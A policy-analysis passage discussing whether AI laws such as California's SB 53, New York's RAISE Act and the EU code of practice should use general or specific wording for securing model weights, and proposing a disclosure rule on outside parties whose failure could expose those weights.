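The main argument for general wording is that security technology changes faster than legislation. The EU code's list includes storing encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a type of security chip. If the law strictly required this, a developer that kept its keys on a separate key server could be breaking the law even if its design was safer. The code avoids this by allowing alternatives. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its own fixed list of controls.

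General wording also lets developers keep useful details from attackers. But a regulator can receive a full explanation while the public receives a summary, as under the EU code. However, an office that holds unredacted reports from every leading developer is an attractive target for the same states that want the weights.

Critics object that a company can satisfy a general requirement without being secure. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that federal agencies should be able to set and enforce formal standards. It contrasts SB 53 with the RAISE Act as it then stood, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections and so offered recourse against a company that failed to provide them. New York has since replaced that version with one based on disclosure.

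The need for flexibility is a good reason not to write a list of controls into law, but the law could still require developers to disclose their security assumptions. A rule requiring them to name every outside party whose failure could expose the weights would not tie them to any technology and would reveal little to attackers. New York could probably introduce such a rule without passing another law, because the RAISE Act lets the state's new AI office consider additional publication requirements that promote safety and transparency.
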